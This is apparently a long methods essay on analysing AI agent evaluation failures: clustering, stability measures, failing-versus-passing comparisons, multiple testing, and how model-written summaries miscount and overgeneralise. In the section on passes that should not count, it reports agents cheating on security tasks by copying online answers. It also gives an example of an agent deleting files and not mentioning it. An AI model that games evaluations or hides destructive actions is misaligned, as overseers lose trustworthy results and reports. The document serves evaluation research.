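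PALLA starts with 50 to 500 outputs from a model. An automatic checker, such as a compiler, separates the valid outputs from the invalid ones and, where it can, sorts the invalid ones by type of error. GPT-5.4-mini then reads each group of errors alongside valid outputs and writes short Python functions that should recognise the errors. PALLA tests every function, keeps those that catch errors without rejecting valid outputs in the sample, and sends the others back to GPT-5.4-mini with the reason each one failed.

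Some of the filters are simple. When Qwen2.5-7B writes MLIR, a language used inside compilers, it often calls operators that don't exist. A filter that looks for three of these names caught 35.0% of the model's MLIR errors. The three most active filters for this model and language together caught 51.7%, and all 20 caught 74.2%.

That last figure is better than typical. Kim and colleagues tested five models on four kinds of output, and across the 20 combinations the share caught by the top three filters ranged from 0 to 75.5%, with a median of about 37%. The zero was for Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript, where the model wrote valid code 95% of the time, which left only 25 failures to learn from.

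The main advantage of a filter in an evaluation is that it determines exactly which runs belong to a group. Anyone can run it on the whole corpus with very little compute and get the same count. Filters suit faults that leave a recognisable trace in the text, such as malformed tool calls or the same command run five times in a row. A fault such as misreading the question is probably too hard to detect reliably with a filter.

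A filter that works for one model can also fail for another. PALLA learned to reject Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript outputs when they began with blank space, because those outputs were almost always empty. Gemma often puts a blank line before a good answer, so the same filter would reject most of its outputs.

### How many groups, and how many per run

The right number of groups depends on what the reader has to decide. Someone comparing two agents may want three broad categories, while an engineer choosing what to fix needs narrower ones. Jiang and colleagues provide both by arranging 12 failure modes under three headings. Reporting how the main findings change between, say, 8 and 15 groups is more informative than defending one number.

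Allowing only one category per run makes the percentages add up to 100, but it hides faults that occur together. CLEAR allows several per answer. Yehudai and colleagues used it to analyse answers from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge found a problem in 21.6% of the answers, but the shares for the nine issues add up to 47.3%, so each faulty answer had about 2.2 issues on average. Adding the shares for two issues can therefore count the same answer twice, so the sum doesn't show how many failures fixing both might address.

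Overlap can also show that two categories are really one. On TechQA, a set of technical support questions, CLEAR flagged "Omission of necessary details or steps" in 36.3% of Mixtral's answers and "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses" in 31.2%. Only 48.1% of the answers had any issue, so at least 19.4% had both (36.3 + 31.2 − 48.1). That is well over half of the answers in the second category.

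### Catch-all categories

Both of those TechQA categories are broad enough to describe most unsatisfactory answers. Models produce such categories easily, since a vague name fits every note in a mixed group. In a trial of CLEAR with 12 AI practitioners and researchers, some participants also complained that the issues were vague or that they couldn't tell which errors mattered most.

Counts for vague categories are also unreliable. In the GSM8K results, "Failure to verify or cross-check results" applies to only 0.2% of Mixtral's answers, but 13.2% contained calculation errors, many of which a proper check would presumably have caught. The 0.2% is best read as the share of critiques in which the judge mentioned a missing check, which it had no reason to do every time.

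A useful test of a category is whether its description also fits failures picked at random from other groups. If it often does, the category needs a narrower description or should be split. The model that assigns runs to categories should be able to choose "none of these", because otherwise it will put odd cases into the broadest category. The report should include the share of runs that fit no category.

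### Rare failures that matter

Grouping failures brings out the common ones and can hide rare, serious ones. Suppose that in 200 failed runs, an agent formats dates wrongly in 60 and deletes a user's files in 2. The deletions are far worse, but HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five can't give them their own cluster, and a language model asked for recurring issues will probably group them under "ran an incorrect command".

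Sampling makes this worse. Jiang and colleagues drew their 240 transcripts from 8,135 records and warn that the list may underrepresent rare behaviour. A purely random sample of that size would have a 30% chance of missing a fault present in 0.5% of the records, or about 40 runs.

Better clustering won't fix this, because severity has little to do with how many similar notes there are. It is safer to look for serious behaviour separately, before grouping. A team can list the few things it most needs to know about, such as deleted data or actions outside the permitted scope, and run a scanner for each over every transcript, including those of passing runs.

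### Whether the groups survive a rerun

To find out whether a grouping is stable, one can repeat the analysis and compare the results. The usual measure is the *adjusted Rand index*, or ARI, which looks at every possible pair of runs. Let *T* be the number of pairs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ the numbers of pairs that the two groupings place together, and *S* the number that both place together. By chance alone, one would expect *E* = *P*₁*P*₂ / *T* shared pairs. Then

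ARI = (*S* − *E*) / ((*P*₁ + *P*₂)/2 − *E*)

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. The four notes above form six pairs. The first reading order puts only A and B together, and the second only A and C, so *S* is 0, *E* is 1/6, and the ARI is −0.2, slightly worse than chance. Both lists contain the same three category names, so a reader who compared only the names would think the analysis had replicated perfectly.

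Chirkova and colleagues used the index to compare machine groupings with human ones. They wrote notes on 297 failures from 12 datasets of translation, question answering and other text tasks, then sorted each dataset's notes into groups. The models grouped notes that GPT-4o had written on the same failures. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's notes matched the human notes.

| Grouping method | ARI, real failures | ARI, synthetic notes |
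|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one note at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, all notes in one prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, one note at a time | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, all notes in one prompt | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The researchers made the synthetic notes by listing issues and having GPT-4o reword each one many times. A high score on these notes shows that a method can recognise paraphrases, which is necessary but much easier than sorting real failures. With a single prompt, GPT-4o's score on the synthetic notes fell from 1 for 100 notes to 0.05 for 1,000. The clustering algorithms may have done worse because their embeddings came from BERT, an early language model, and current language models may well do better than GPT-4o did.

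Inaccurate notes only partly explain the low scores on real failures. On school maths problems, 88.2% of GPT-4o's notes matched the human ones, but the groupings had an ARI of just 0.04. That dataset had only 17 failures, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that people and models can agree about what went wrong in each case and still disagree about which cases belong together.

One of the better results was an ARI of 0.36, on a task where a model had to rewrite offensive sentences politely. The table pairs each human category with the closest one in GPT-4o's report.

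| Human category | Human count | GPT-4o count |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence still offensive | 7 | 12 |
| Wrote English instead of Russian | 6 | 6 |
| Refused to answer | 6 | 2 |
| Changed the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Added a comment | 4 | 4 |
| Left out part of the sentence | 3 | 1 |
| Replied to the sentence instead | 2 | 1 |

GPT-4o found all seven categories, but a developer who relied on its counts would rank refusals near the bottom, whereas the annotator had them tied for second.

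None of this directly measures agreement between reruns. Chirkova and colleagues averaged over three runs, and agreement with the human groups varied by about 0.05, but two groupings can be equally far from the human one and just as far from each other. Huang and colleagues came closer by varying HDBSCAN's settings. They took pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting and calculated how often each pair stayed together under the others. The average was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model under test. They regard this as high, though at the lower end pairs were apart in almost half of the settings on average. The test also kept the error descriptions fixed.

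A proper rerun should start from the transcripts and write new notes, because Canale and Soulis found that the notes change from one reading to the next. Changing the judge model can alter the categories even more. Yehudai and colleagues found that, on the same agent transcripts, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote short, general descriptions of issues, such as "Misused tool arguments or invoked the wrong tool". GPT-5's descriptions were about twice as long and more often concerned faulty logic or missing checks, including one about a specific mistake in combining parts of a database query.

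### Discovery or artefact?

These results could mean that the groups are mainly products of the analysis. K-means always returns the number of groups the analyst requests, and a language model will nearly always find names for them. The search for failures can also create groups in the data. When ProbeLLM finds a failure, it generates close variations on the same question, and these form the dense regions that HDBSCAN looks for. Some of the clusters must therefore come from the search, although Huang and colleagues treat a high number of clusters as a sign that a model fails in many different ways. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem in agent evaluations. Ten failed runs of one task share so many details that they may form their own cluster, so a report should give the number of tasks in each group as well as the number of runs.

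Comparison with human labels is only modestly reassuring. Yehudai and colleagues matched the issues from Agentic CLEAR to the categories that people had used to mark errors in 117 transcripts, and scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall. Averaged over categories, GPT-5's issues scored 0.459, compared with 0.288 for random guesses weighted by how common each category was. Yehudai and colleagues describe the alignment as strong, but when every label counts equally, GPT-5's issues scored 0.497, and a rule that always predicted the same four categories scored 0.459 on that measure.

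Some groups, however, are plainly real. Qwen2.5-7B keeps inventing MLIR operators. That they don't exist doesn't depend on the choice of embedding or judge, and a one-line search finds them. Huang and colleagues gave annotators four failures from one cluster and one from another, and the annotators picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Differences in topic could explain much of that success, but the clusters are clearly not random.

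Grouping failures can also lead to the right fix. In a later version of their paper, Chirkova and colleagues (2026) used the reports to revise a simple system that answered questions about dates. The largest category in the first report was correct answers that the grader had rejected because the system wrote "(A) 10/15/1924" and the grader accepted only "(A)". Two rounds of changes raised the score from 4% to 62%. The grading problem was real, though a person who read five of the failures would probably have noticed it without the report.

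Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a "real" grouping must be the only correct one. The four notes can be grouped by what was missing from the machine or by what the agent did about it. Both groupings describe actual events, yet the ARI between them is below zero. A low ARI is therefore evidence against the claim that a corpus contains exactly these seven kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence against the claim that some runs contain a retry loop.

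The second claim depends on whether someone can decide which runs belong to the group without using the method that produced it. For "missing package", they can search the transcripts for the error message. For "repeats a failed command", they can count consecutive identical commands. There is no such test for "weak reasoning", and the runs assigned to it may change with a different judge. Where a test exists, the team should apply it to every run in the corpus to measure prevalence. The size of the original cluster is a poor substitute because the cluster leaves out the runs that HDBSCAN labelled as noise, the runs placed in another category because of their second fault, and every run that passed.

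## Comparing failing runs with passing runs

A pattern can be real, easy to check and present in most failing runs, and still have nothing to do with why they failed. Suppose an agent makes 300 runs and fails 180 of them. A scanner finds that 108 of the failing runs, or 60%, repeat a command that has just failed. But the habit is almost as common in the passing runs, appearing in 66 of 120, or 55%, so it may not be what needs fixing.

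| | Failed | Passed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a failed command | 108 | 66 | 62% |
| Does not repeat one | 72 | 54 | 57% |
| All runs | 180 | 120 | 60% |

The 5-point gap could easily be chance. If a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ failing runs and a share *p*₂ of *n*₂ passing runs show the trait, then

95% margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

The margin of error here is about 11 points, so the habit could be anywhere from 6 points less common to 16 points more common in failing runs than in passing ones. The habit may still do some harm, but a team would need about 1,500 failing and 1,500 passing runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

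The comparison also requires the scanner to apply the same question to both sets of runs, preferably without access to the verdicts. Suppose the true rate is 55% in both sets, or 99 of the 180 failures. If the model has the verdicts and flags faults more readily in failed runs, it has to misread only nine of the other 81 failures to report 108, or 60%. Failure notes can't supply the comparison if the note-writer reads only failures.

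Some gaps are too large to be chance. In the Humanity's Last Exam corpus that Manglik and colleagues collected, the agent answered 26.6% of questions correctly in the 207 runs where it used a tool, and 9.3% in the 43 where it used none. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 7 to 28 points. This doesn't establish that the agent would do better if it used its tools more often, because it chose when to use them. The questions on which it used none may have been harder or less suited to searching, and it may have hung in some of those runs before it could call a tool.

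### When difficult tasks create the gap

The following invented example has 300 runs, half of them on hard tasks. The figures are the runs that failed.

| | With the trait | Without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Easy tasks | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All tasks | 90 of 150 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

The trait seems to raise the overall failure rate from 40% to 60%, but it makes no difference within each level of difficulty. The overall gap appears because two-thirds of the runs with the trait are on hard tasks, compared with one-third of the runs without it. Difficulty is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the trait and the outcome. A significance test would not reveal the error, because the 20-point gap is well outside the test's 11-point margin. Collecting more runs of the same kind would only make the false conclusion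 look more certain.

The usual remedy is to compare passing and failing runs within each level of difficulty, then average the differences. The difficulty ratings should come from outside the runs being analysed, such as from the benchmark's own levels or the pass rates of other agents. On SpreadsheetBench, a good first step is to separate cell-level from sheet-level tasks. The agent failed far more often on cell-level tasks, so any habit that is more common on them will look harmful when all the runs are pooled.

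If the agent attempted each task several times, the team can compare failing and passing runs of the same task. This removes every stable difference between tasks from the comparison, including those nobody thought to measure. However, it also excludes tasks the agent always fails, because they have no passing runs, and those may be the tasks the team most wants to understand.

Analysts can also adjust for too much. If repeating commands uses up the agent's steps, comparing only runs of equal length hides the harm, because the extra length is how the repetition causes failures. Analysts should match runs on what was fixed before the behaviour began, such as the task and the state of the machine. Even then, a confounder such as a network fault that affected only some runs could cause both the repeated commands and the failures.

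### Testing forty patterns at once

A language model can propose 40 candidate patterns in a few minutes. If a team tests each one at the 5% level, a pattern with no real link to failure has a 5% chance of looking significant. With 40 independent tests and no real patterns, the chance of at least one false find is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

On average there would be two. The summary would probably describe them in detail and omit the other 38, so the reader could not tell how many had failed the test.

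The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false finds among the patterns that a team reports. It uses each pattern's *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least that large if the pattern had no link to failure. For *m* patterns and a tolerated share *q*:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and keep the first *k* patterns.

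Suppose there are 40 patterns and *q* is 10%. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.1. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure keeps three patterns. Testing each pattern at 5% would keep all five. The stricter Bonferroni rule, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would keep only one.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. It also requires *m* to count every pattern tested, not only those that reached the draft. That count is hard to establish when a summariser has looked at many possible differences and recorded only the interesting ones.

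Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Manglik and colleagues found an improvement with a p-value of 0.017 in one of their repair experiments, but it was no longer significant after a Holm correction for four comparisons. This correction limits the chance of getting even one false positive.

### Ten runs of one task

All of these calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs of the same task are not. If a task needs a package that the machine lacks, the agent may repeat the failed installation in all ten attempts, and the ten runs then provide little more evidence about the agent's general habits than one would.

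Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If *n* runs consist of equal groups of *m* runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, then

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 40 tasks with ten runs each, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the effective number of runs is 400/5.5, or about 73. Running each task 100 times would raise it only to 79, and further runs of the same tasks could never raise it above 80. Running 400 different tasks once each would give the full 400.

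At the same correlation, each model's 710 runs in the AI Security Institute's case study, ten per task, would carry about as much information as 129 independent runs. The correlation can be higher. When Manglik and colleagues evaluated 12 modified versions of a scaffold three times each, scores for the same version had a correlation of 0.86, so the 36 scores carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. They averaged each version's three scores before comparing versions, which avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly.

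A team can do the same with tasks by calculating the share of runs with the trait for each task and treating each task as one data point. The formula applies most directly to a single share, such as a prevalence or a pass rate. It is only a rough guide for a gap between failing and passing runs, because runs of the same task may appear in both groups, and some of the task's peculiarities then cancel out.

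### Statistical debugging

Software engineers worked on a similar problem long before language models could read transcripts. Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, wanted to find the causes of crashes by comparing many successful and failed runs of a program. They added code that checked simple conditions, called *predicates*, while the program ran, such as whether a function had returned a negative number. For each predicate *P* they calculated

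Failure(*P*) = failed runs in which *P* was true / all runs in which *P* was true

Context(*P*) = failed runs that checked *P* / all runs that checked *P*

Increase(*P*) = Failure(*P*) − Context(*P*)

The subtraction removes conditions that hold only because the program is already about to crash. In one of the paper's examples, a program crashes whenever a certain pointer is empty. It sets a variable to zero after finding the pointer empty but before crashing. Every run in which the variable is zero at that line crashes, so Failure is 100%. But every run that reaches the line crashes, so Context is also 100%, and Increase is zero.

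Context matters for agents too, because an agent can repeat a failed command only if a command has failed, which is itself a sign of trouble. Suppose a command failed in 240 of the 300 runs in the opening example, and 156 of those 240 runs failed. Context is then 65% and Failure 62%, so Increase is about −3 points. Among the runs where a command failed, those where the agent repeated it failed less often than those where it didn't (62% against 73%). This difference could be due to chance, but there is no longer evidence that repeating a failed command does harm.

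Liblit and colleagues keep a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies entirely above zero. They then have to decide which of the remaining predicates matter most. Ranking by the number of failures favours conditions that many different bugs share, such as a long command line, which they call *super-bug predictors*. The equivalent for agents might be "the run was long". Ranking by Increase favours special cases. In MOSS, a program that detects plagiarism, the top eight predicates by Increase each covered between 10 and 23 of the 5,598 failed runs. The researchers therefore balance the two:

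Importance(*P*) = 2 / ( 1/Increase(*P*) + log *N*/log *F*(*P*) )

where *F*(*P*) is the number of failed runs in which *P* was true and *N* is the number of all failed runs. After choosing the top predicate, they discard every run in which it was true and rank the rest again, as if someone had fixed that bug. This allows rarer bugs to rise up the list.

They put nine bugs into MOSS, seven of which caused failures in the test runs. The first eight predicates on the final list covered all seven bugs, including one bug that occurred less than a tenth as often as the most common one. For Rhythmbox, a music player, the method reduced 857,384 predicates to 15.

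Discarding the runs that a leading pattern explains would be just as useful with agents. But Liblit and colleagues had about 32,000 runs of each program and conditions that a computer could check exactly. An agent evaluation may have a few hundred runs, and many of the interesting traits, such as ignoring an instruction, have no exact test. Short programs like PALLA's filters could check for malformed tool calls and similar faults, but someone has to propose the other traits in words.

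### Letting a language model propose the traits

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, present D5, a system that finds differences between two collections of text. A language model reads a few samples from each collection, along with the user's goal, and proposes a trait. The system repeats this with different samples until it has 60 proposals. A smaller model then judges whether each trait applies to texts across half of each collection, and the system estimates

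validity = share of collection A with the trait − share of collection B with the trait

If A contains the failing runs and B the passing runs, this is the gap from the opening example. D5 keeps traits with a p-value of at most 0.001.

The test matters because many of the proposals are wrong. On artificial collections with a known difference, a GPT-4 proposal picked at random was correct 8% of the time. The proposal that scored best in the test was correct much more often, at 27%, but was still wrong in most cases.

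The model's judgments also make differences look larger than people's judgments do. Zhong and colleagues kept the other half of each collection for human raters. In the five discoveries they describe in most detail, the model's estimate of the gap was 1.4 to 3 times the human estimate. For example, the model estimated a 38-point gap in complaints about legroom between a budget airline and its parent, while people estimated 16 points. Part of the discrepancy may come from selection, since the system chose traits that scored well on its own half of the data. Uncertain answers from raters would also have narrowed the human estimate of the gap.

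Human raters tested 21 discoveries, and 13 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%. The researchers chose these 21 partly because they were likely to give small p-values with fewer than 200 samples, so the result is not an estimate of how many of D5's 3,296 discoveries were true.

A large gap can also be uninformative. Zhong and colleagues give the example of comparing high-scoring and low-scoring essays and getting the description "achieves higher scores". This description has perfect validity, but it only restates how the researchers divided the essays. The description "implements the wrong mathematical model" had much the same problem when applied to failed answers on Humanity's Last Exam.

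*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models' answers to the same questions, so the two sets can't differ in the difficulty of their prompts. In the usual set-up, GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of answers, five at a time, and proposes traits such as "formal or friendly". Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair shows more of the trait. Each judges every pair twice, with the order reversed, and if its choice depends on the order, the system records a tie for that judge. The system drops traits on which the judges agree little better than chance (a kappa below 0.2) or which barely separate the two models being compared. It then looks for new traits in the pairs whose answers the existing traits don't distinguish.

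Dunlap and colleagues compared two models' answers to maths problems, using only questions that both models had answered correctly, because otherwise their system might have found mainly differences between right and wrong answers. The traits it found predicted which model had written an answer 97% of the time. Llama-3-405B, for example, used more headings and explained its steps at greater length. Someone comparing failing and passing runs can't hold the outcome constant, but can still match each failure with a pass on the same task.

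A trait that separates two groups well may still matter little to the result. In real conversations, VibeCheck's traits identified the model with 80% accuracy but predicted which answer people preferred with only 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance predicted preferences about as well.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with differences that people had noticed between ChatGPT's and humans' answers. VibeCheck found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it keeps too strictly to the literal question. The researchers suspect that the proposing model missed these weaknesses because it shares them. This is a particular concern in failure analysis, where the summariser often comes from the same model family as the agent. The researchers also warn that the judges are often wrong and that running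 VibeCheck again can produce different traits.

### Scouts and Investigators

The Insights Generator, by Manglik and colleagues, applies the same idea to agent transcripts. Models called *Scouts* propose hypotheses. Each *Investigator* then tests one hypothesis and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A model called the *Orchestrator* runs Scouts and Investigators as many times as it chooses, then writes a report that should include only confirmed findings.

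Scouts also look for things the agent failed to do, which a search can't find directly. They predict what an agent that had done the right thing would have written, search for that text, and compare the runs with and without it. An Investigator starts with statistics over all the runs, has a model extract relevant features from 50 to 100 of them, and then compares groups two or three times with different samples. It is instructed not to draw general conclusions from comparisons of fewer than 20 runs.

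This is a sensible division of work, but the test is less independent than it sounds. An Investigator that tests a hypothesis on the whole corpus reuses the runs that suggested it. Those runs may be most of the corpus, since a Scout's sample can include 200 runs and the corpora that Manglik and colleagues analysed contained only 236 to 296. The published instructions also include a request for p-values but no mention of correcting for the number of hypotheses. A team with enough runs could improve on this by holding back half of its tasks until the hypotheses are final.

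The system also skips testing when the budget is small. On long professional tasks, the Orchestrator sent out no Investigators with a budget of $10 or $25 per report, so those reports contained untested hypotheses. With no cap, it used 12 Investigators per round and spent about $174.

Manglik and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing some of them and having LLM judges compare the resulting reports in pairs. One version left all the work to the Orchestrator, and another used helpers with no separate roles. The table averages results for SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Win rates come from the paired comparisons, which also included other systems, and rubric scores run from 0 to 3.

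| Version | Win rate, Claude Opus 4.6 judge | Win rate, GPT-5.4 judge | Rubric, Opus 4.6 | Rubric, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only | 29.9% | 32.3% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| General helpers | 65.6% | 65.4% | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Scouts and Investigators | 76.0% | 79.9% | 1.32 | 1.17 |

Most of the gain comes from having helpers at all, probably because one model can't examine a whole corpus repeatedly within its own context. The evidence for giving the helpers separate roles is weaker. Both judges preferred the full system's reports in paired comparisons, but GPT-5.4's rubric scores for the full system were close to its scores for the version with general helpers. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.4 scored the version with general helpers higher, at 1.69 against 1.48.

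Another of these tests gives a reason to distrust the rubric. When the researchers removed the tool that extracts features from each run, the report's score on the professional tasks rose from 1.50 to 1.68 with Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 1.49 to 1.76 with GPT-5.4. But 18.2% of the findings in that report cited runs that didn't exist, and the version without the tool did worst when a coding agent used its reports to make repairs.

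Manglik and colleagues also compared the full Insights Generator with four statistical baselines. One used Liblit and colleagues' method to rank tool calls, error messages and phrases. Another ran significance tests on 40 to 60 features of the runs, corrected for multiple testing, and looked for groups where failures were concentrated. In the other two, Opus 4.6 wrote a report in a single call, from either the statistical results or 20 runs selected by keyword search. The baselines won none of their 48 rounds against the Insights Generator.

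The result is consistent, but the 48 rounds are not 48 independent results. They come from 12 pairs of reports (four baselines on three benchmarks), each read in both orders by two judges. The judges were LLMs told to choose the report that an engineer would find more useful for fixing the agent. Judges told this will usually prefer an explanation to a table of correlations, whether or not the explanation is true. The best baseline cost at most $0.25 per report, while the Insights Generator cost between $17 and $174, so a team could reasonably run the cheap statistics first and use them to check the claims in the expensive report.

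### Passes that should not count

Passing runs are a poor standard of comparison if some of them passed for the wrong reasons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past evaluations for cheating and found agents that had solved security puzzles by looking up the answers or walkthroughs online. Tasks based on old software bugs offer a similar shortcut, because a later version of the code already contains the fix. Such a pass can mislead even if the agent broke no stated rule, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, doesn't limit the term "cheating" to breaches of explicit instructions.

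Suppose that 30 of the 120 passes in the opening example came from copied solutions, and that in all 30 the agent repeated failed commands before it gave up and searched for an answer. The agent then repeated failed commands in 36 of the 90 genuine passes, or 40%. The gap between failures and genuine passes is 20 points instead of 5, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the false passes had hidden a difference worth investigating. False passes could also create a misleading difference, such as making "searches the web early" look like a strength.

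Finding passing runs that relied on cheating takes a different kind of scanner. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one in which several language models review each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. They also see the intended solution and the original score, which shouldn't be hidden here because they have to judge whether the agent earned it. The reviewers separately mark cases where cheating led directly to success, because an agent may try to cheat, fail, and then solve the task properly. They give a confidence rating and the relevant message numbers so that a person can check the important cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results.

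Honest passes are also worth reading, particularly those that show the suspected fault. In the 36 that repeated a failed command, the agent may have tried once more and then changed its approach, while the agents in failing runs tried ten times. The useful pattern would then be "repeats a failed command more than twice", which the team should test on runs that nobody has read yet. The team should also look for failures that don't belong in the comparison, such as the correct answers that a faulty grader rejected on CORE-Bench, because removing doubtful runs from only one group can create a new difference between the groups.

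## How model-written summaries invent and overstate patterns

A summary can be false even when the failure notes are accurate, the groups are sensible and the comparison with passing runs is fair. The summariser can go wrong when it chooses what to read, keeps a tally or puts the result into words. It probably overstates a real pattern more often than it invents a false one.

### Reading only some of the runs

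Manglik and colleagues analysed SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam corpora that each contain more text than a model can take in at once. Their Insights Generator therefore works partly from samples, search results and condensed text. A search returns 20 runs by default. Claude Haiku 4.5 summarises individual transcripts, in stages if they are long, so the larger model that draws the conclusions may not see the original wording.

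A small random sample gives a rough estimate that is right on average. If 4 of 20 randomly chosen runs show a fault, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. Search results are worse evidence of how common a fault is, because the search picks runs that resemble the fault. Suppose 30 of 300 runs contain a retry loop, and a search for "the command failed again" returns 20 runs, 15 of which contain one. It would be true to write "15 of the 20 runs examined contain a retry loop". If the summariser shortens this to "most runs contain a retry loop", the claim is false, because only 10% of all the runs do.

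The Insights Generator's Investigators guard against this by measuring each pattern across all or a large part of the corpus. The cheapest reports on professional tasks were produced without this step, so their percentages could come from the 10 to 30 runs on which a Scout had tested the pattern.

### Losing count

Giving the summariser the whole corpus would not solve the problem, because language models miscount items in long inputs. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) measured this with documents made of many short items, such as text messages and news headlines. Each item belongs to a category that a model can easily recognise, such as spam or not spam. The model must answer questions about the whole collection: which category is most common, how many items belong to it, or whether it became more common after a certain date. A summariser that reads 200 failure notes and reports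 the main causes is doing much the same task.

The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models, by document length. A document of 128,000 tokens is about as long as a novel.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
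| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every item to find out whether the models were misreading items or losing track of them. The labels raised scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points across four models, and did not help consistently more on longer documents. So the main difficulty was finding the relevant items and adding them up. A summariser could have a correct note for every failure and still get the share of each type of failure wrong if it tallies the notes by reading them.

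For counts, the scoring is somewhat stricter than a summary requires. A numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so a count that is off by 1 scores 0.75 and a count that is off by 10 scores 0.06. A document of 128,000 tokens can hold more than 2,000 short items, and an error of 10 would hardly change a percentage of that many. But many of the questions ask only which category is most common or which of two is larger, and errors on those would change the order of a list of failure causes.

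GPT-5.2 scored low for a different reason. On documents of 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. The benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer, but an engineer would usually prefer a summariser that reports that it can't count the failures to one that gives a wrong number. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its allowance of text while reasoning.

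The newer GPT-5.4 has the same difficulty. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), its performance on Oolong begins to decline once documents exceed about 40,000 tokens, although that test used only ten questions of each of three kinds. Letting a model write code helps, but its counts are still far from reliable. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scores 59.2% on 199 questions when it reads the full document, 64.4% when it can call itself on parts of the document, and 71.8% when it works as a coding agent.

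Giving a model tools can also make its answers worse. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and code execution, with up to five steps, to answer questions about transcripts of a role-playing game. On questions about one episode, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the transcript directly, and on questions about two episodes, it scored 18 points lower. A model that counts only its search results will leave out anything the search didn't return.

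### Asking for patterns

Asking a model for patterns implies that there are patterns to find. Manglik and colleagues gave every system they compared the same question, which included the instruction "Surface the notable behavioural patterns in the corpus". They also asked for recurring errors, silent failures, inefficiencies and unexpected strengths, each with a prevalence and at least three to five cited runs. Systems could mark a finding as refuted or inconclusive, but nothing in the question suggested that there might be little to report.

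The instructions put a second pressure on Investigators by asking each one to submit at least 8 to 10 pieces of evidence, each with a word-for-word quotation and an explanation that connects the run to the broader pattern. If only five runs clearly show the fault, the easiest way to meet the target is to count a few unclear ones. The instructions do include sensible safeguards, such as telling Investigators to save only the runs they are confident show the pattern. Manglik and colleagues did not vary the wording of the instructions, so their results can't show how many findings the request itself produced.

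*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect more directly by asking models to summarise the information on a given topic across several news articles or conversations. When the documents contained nothing on the topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o 44% of the time. The later model did much better, and both are now old, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. An engineer creates the same situation by asking "How does the agent misuse its search tool?" about runs in which it doesn't.

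Belem and colleagues also found that, on average, up to 75% of the content of a model's summary was unsupported, with errors more common towards the end. When they examined more than 700 of the summary points by hand, they found that most of the errors came from ignoring the instructions or writing something too generic, rather than inventing content. In a summary of failed runs, a generic point might be "the agent struggles with complex tasks", which fits almost any set of runs.

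### From one run to "often"

A summary can easily turn one dramatic run into a general statement. "The agent deletes files and hides it" is shorter and more striking than "In one of 180 failed runs, the agent deleted a file and did not mention it". Linguists call the first sentence a *generic*. It gives no frequency, so readers guess one, and a single counterexample doesn't refute it.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

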